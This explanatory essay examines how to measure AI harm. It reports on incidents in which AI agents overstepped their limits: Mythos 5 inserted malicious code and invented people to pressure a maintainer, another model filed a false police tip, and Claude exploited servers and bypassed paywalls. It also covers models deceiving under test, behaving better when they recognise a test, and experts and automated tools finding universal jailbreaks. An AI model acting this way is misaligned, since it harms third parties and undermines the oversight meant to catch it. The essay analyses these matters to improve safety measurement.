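An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how much a measure of harm depends on what people decide to count. AISI had set agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

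AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) came out in August, and AISI and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis on 23 October. The same event produces four very different numbers.

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Test runs in which an agent overstepped | 10 of 122 |
| Separate unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Cases of real-world harm found | 0 |

All four are correct. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists everything under one incident number, 1633. AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained effort.

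A rate can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But they weren't, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. So nobody can use the 21% to estimate how often Mythos 5 would overstep in ordinary use.

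The zero is just as hard to interpret, because a graph of harm would look the same whether attempts failed or were never made. A human reviewer refused Mythos 5's malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Counts also lag behind events. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Any July total published before October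 would therefore have left the case out.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic described the wider pattern in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. This protects the organisations, but outsiders can't check whether a case already appears in another count.

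The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it searches. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three break-ins at real organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that these involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which staff found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

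An incident rate is useful only if the denominator covers situations in which an incident could have happened. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million. Four in 481 million transcripts is about eight per billion, some 2,500 times lower, even though the number of known incidents had gone up. The larger search included many transcripts in which the model had no internet access and couldn't have broken into anything.

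### Deception under test

Tests avoid some of these problems because researchers control how often a model has the opportunity to misbehave. They repeatedly put the model in a situation that tempts it to lie, cheat or attack, and report the percentage of runs in which it does. OpenAI's "coding deception" rate for GPT-5, which the company misprinted at launch, was one such percentage. Anthropic says the results of its simulated tests of agents are "not real-world incidents", but treats them as early warning signs.

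The latest results don't show a consistent trend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested in replays of the AISI incident and that newer models behaved better. But in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

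The rate also depends heavily on the test. hugobowne lists one test in which the failure rate fell from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In another, where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

A more serious problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the runs it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 24.4%. If its successor has the same habits but recognises four-fifths of the tests, the rate falls to 7.6%. A graph would show misbehaviour down by more than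 two-thirds, although the successor would be just as dangerous in real use.

What a model writes about its situation doesn't fully settle this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

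Nobody could yet draw one line showing safety results for the whole industry. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on safety benchmarks. Developers do run safety tests, but AI News quotes the AI Index's finding that they rarely disclose them using "a common, externally comparable set of benchmarks".

### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

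AISI also measures how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. A result in hours is easy to understand, and like the ozone record, it measures the condition of a protection.

The published trend is encouraging. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of tests, AISI found that the safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as long to defeat in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly likewise reports a rise from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

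According to the same report, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. Readers can therefore already see a capability trend and a safeguard trend from one publisher side by side. But the two don't share a scale, and nobody knows how many extra hours of protection would make up for a given gain in hacking skill.

Hours of expert work may not remain a good unit for measuring how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert would have needed matter much less.

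A graph of the best-protected model would also be misleading because criminals can choose the worst-protected one. Some models have downloadable weights, which anyone can retrain. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biology models worked, but that retraining might undo the protection. It also found that recent open models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A publisher who wanted to warn people should therefore plot the least effort needed to get a dangerous ability from any available model. That line would probably rise much more slowly than AISI's.

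### Clocks

The simplest harm indicator is a clock set by experts. IMD, a Swiss business school, runs the AI Safety Clock, on which midnight represents uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. On 16 March 2026, IMD moved the clock forward two minutes, to 18 minutes before midnight, citing the spread of AI agents and the use of AI in weapons (IMD, 2026).

IMD sets its clock by judging AI's sophistication, autonomy and "execution", meaning its ability to act on things such as infrastructure and weapons, and also considers regulation. The first three are all kinds of capability, so putting the clock beside METR's graph would partly show the same progress twice.

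The minutes also have no fixed meaning. They don't measure time, but a clock encourages readers to work out when midnight will come. IMD (2025) put the clock at 20 minutes to midnight in September 2025, nine minutes closer than at its launch a year earlier. At that pace, midnight would come in December 2027, and at the slower pace of the following six months, in September 2030. The clock doesn't respond quickly to events either. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, IMD's *AI Safety Clock* still showed 18 minutes.

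IMD borrowed the idea for its AI clock from the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set since 1947. The Doomsday Clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been, and ITWeb lists AI among the reasons. A reader who compared the two might conclude that AI is a small part of the danger, since the AI clock is still 18 minutes from midnight. Unlike most capability curves, the Doomsday Clock can also show the danger receding. The *Bulletin* has moved it back eight times, including to 17 minutes in 1991.

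### Did the lake freeze?

A publisher could ask a question that has a yes-or-no answer each year, instead of looking for a better number. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and co-authors tested this with climate data by showing some people a graph of temperatures in a fictional town and others a graph of whether the town's lake froze each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the researchers matched the correlations in the two datasets, so neither had a stronger trend.

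People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature data did. They even thought the temperature itself had changed more. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, but it appeared again with data from real lakes.

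Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest this is because a run of frozen winters followed by a run without ice looks like a sudden break, while temperature rises gradually with a lot of yearly variation. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* calls the sudden shift an "illusion", because the underlying change was gradual. Maps of the ozone layer probably had a similar effect, since they seem to show either a hole or no hole.

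An AI version would need a question that people care about and that somebody can answer reliably. One could be "Did an AI model under test break into a real organisation's computers this quarter?" From the public record for 2026, the answer is yes for the first quarter, because of the January break-in that Anthropic found later, and yes for the third. A yes-or-no answer is much easier to grasp than a rate per million transcripts.

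It would also be less dependable than the lake. Anyone in the town can see whether the lake has frozen, but the January break-in became public only in September. A chart printed in June would probably have marked the first quarter "no" and later needed correcting. The record would also cover only a few years of AI, so readers would see a handful of marks instead of a long run of winters. And if every quarter from now on is a "yes", the record will stop giving new information, as a saturated benchmark does.

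Another question would be "Did AISI's experts defeat every system they tested?" So far the answer has always been yes, so the first no would be both newsworthy and encouraging.

The illusion of a sudden jump doesn't make gradual warming any less real, but a display that makes steady change in AI look abrupt could convince readers that progress had suddenly accelerated when it hadn't.

### How the candidates score

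Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about any of these measures, so the scores below are judgments of how well each one meets the four tests from the ozone case.

| Measure | Do people recognise it? | Do they read it correctly? | Do they see danger in it? | Does it prompt action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Rarely | Poorly, because use and reporting also grow | Somewhat | Little sign of it |
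| Misbehaviour reported on X | Rarely | Poorly, for the same reason | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Deception rates in tests | Rarely | Only with the test conditions explained | Yes | Mostly among developers and testers |
| Effort to defeat safeguards | Hardly ever | Fairly well, as hours of work | Only if it falls | Mostly among developers and testers |
| AI Safety Clock | Through the Doomsday Clock | The direction, but not the amount | Yes | Little sign of it |
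| Yes-or-no record | Nobody publishes one yet | Probably well | Depends on the question | Unknown |

Single incidents work better as warnings than any of the totals. Many people heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and it helped Jacob Coxon's warning spread, but few could say how many incidents the OECD's monitor recorded that month. After its own incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. The details of what one agent did probably influenced these changes more than the count of 19 actions.

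Publishers can also use real numbers to support opposite messages, depending on which measure they choose. A company that wanted to reassure people could print the fall from 25% to 0.8% in one of its tests, while a campaigner could print the near-doubling of cases on X in July.

Even an accurate harm graph could mislead people if it sat beside a steep capability curve. A reader who sees capability rising quickly while harm stays near zero may conclude that AI can become far more powerful without hurting anyone. This is a serious objection to showing the two together, because harm lags behind capability and the worst kind might arrive all at once. Three years without a catastrophe prove very little, since even if the yearly chance were 63%, three such years in a row would happen about 5% of the time. If the chance is growing along with capability, the past is an even poorer guide.

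A better response to this problem is to plot near misses separately from damage, with a note on how each attempt failed. For July 2026, the graph would show no known harm from the AISI incident, and next to it an attempted attack that a human reviewer stopped. Leaving harm out would not solve the problem, because readers of a capability curve can already see that there has been no catastrophe.
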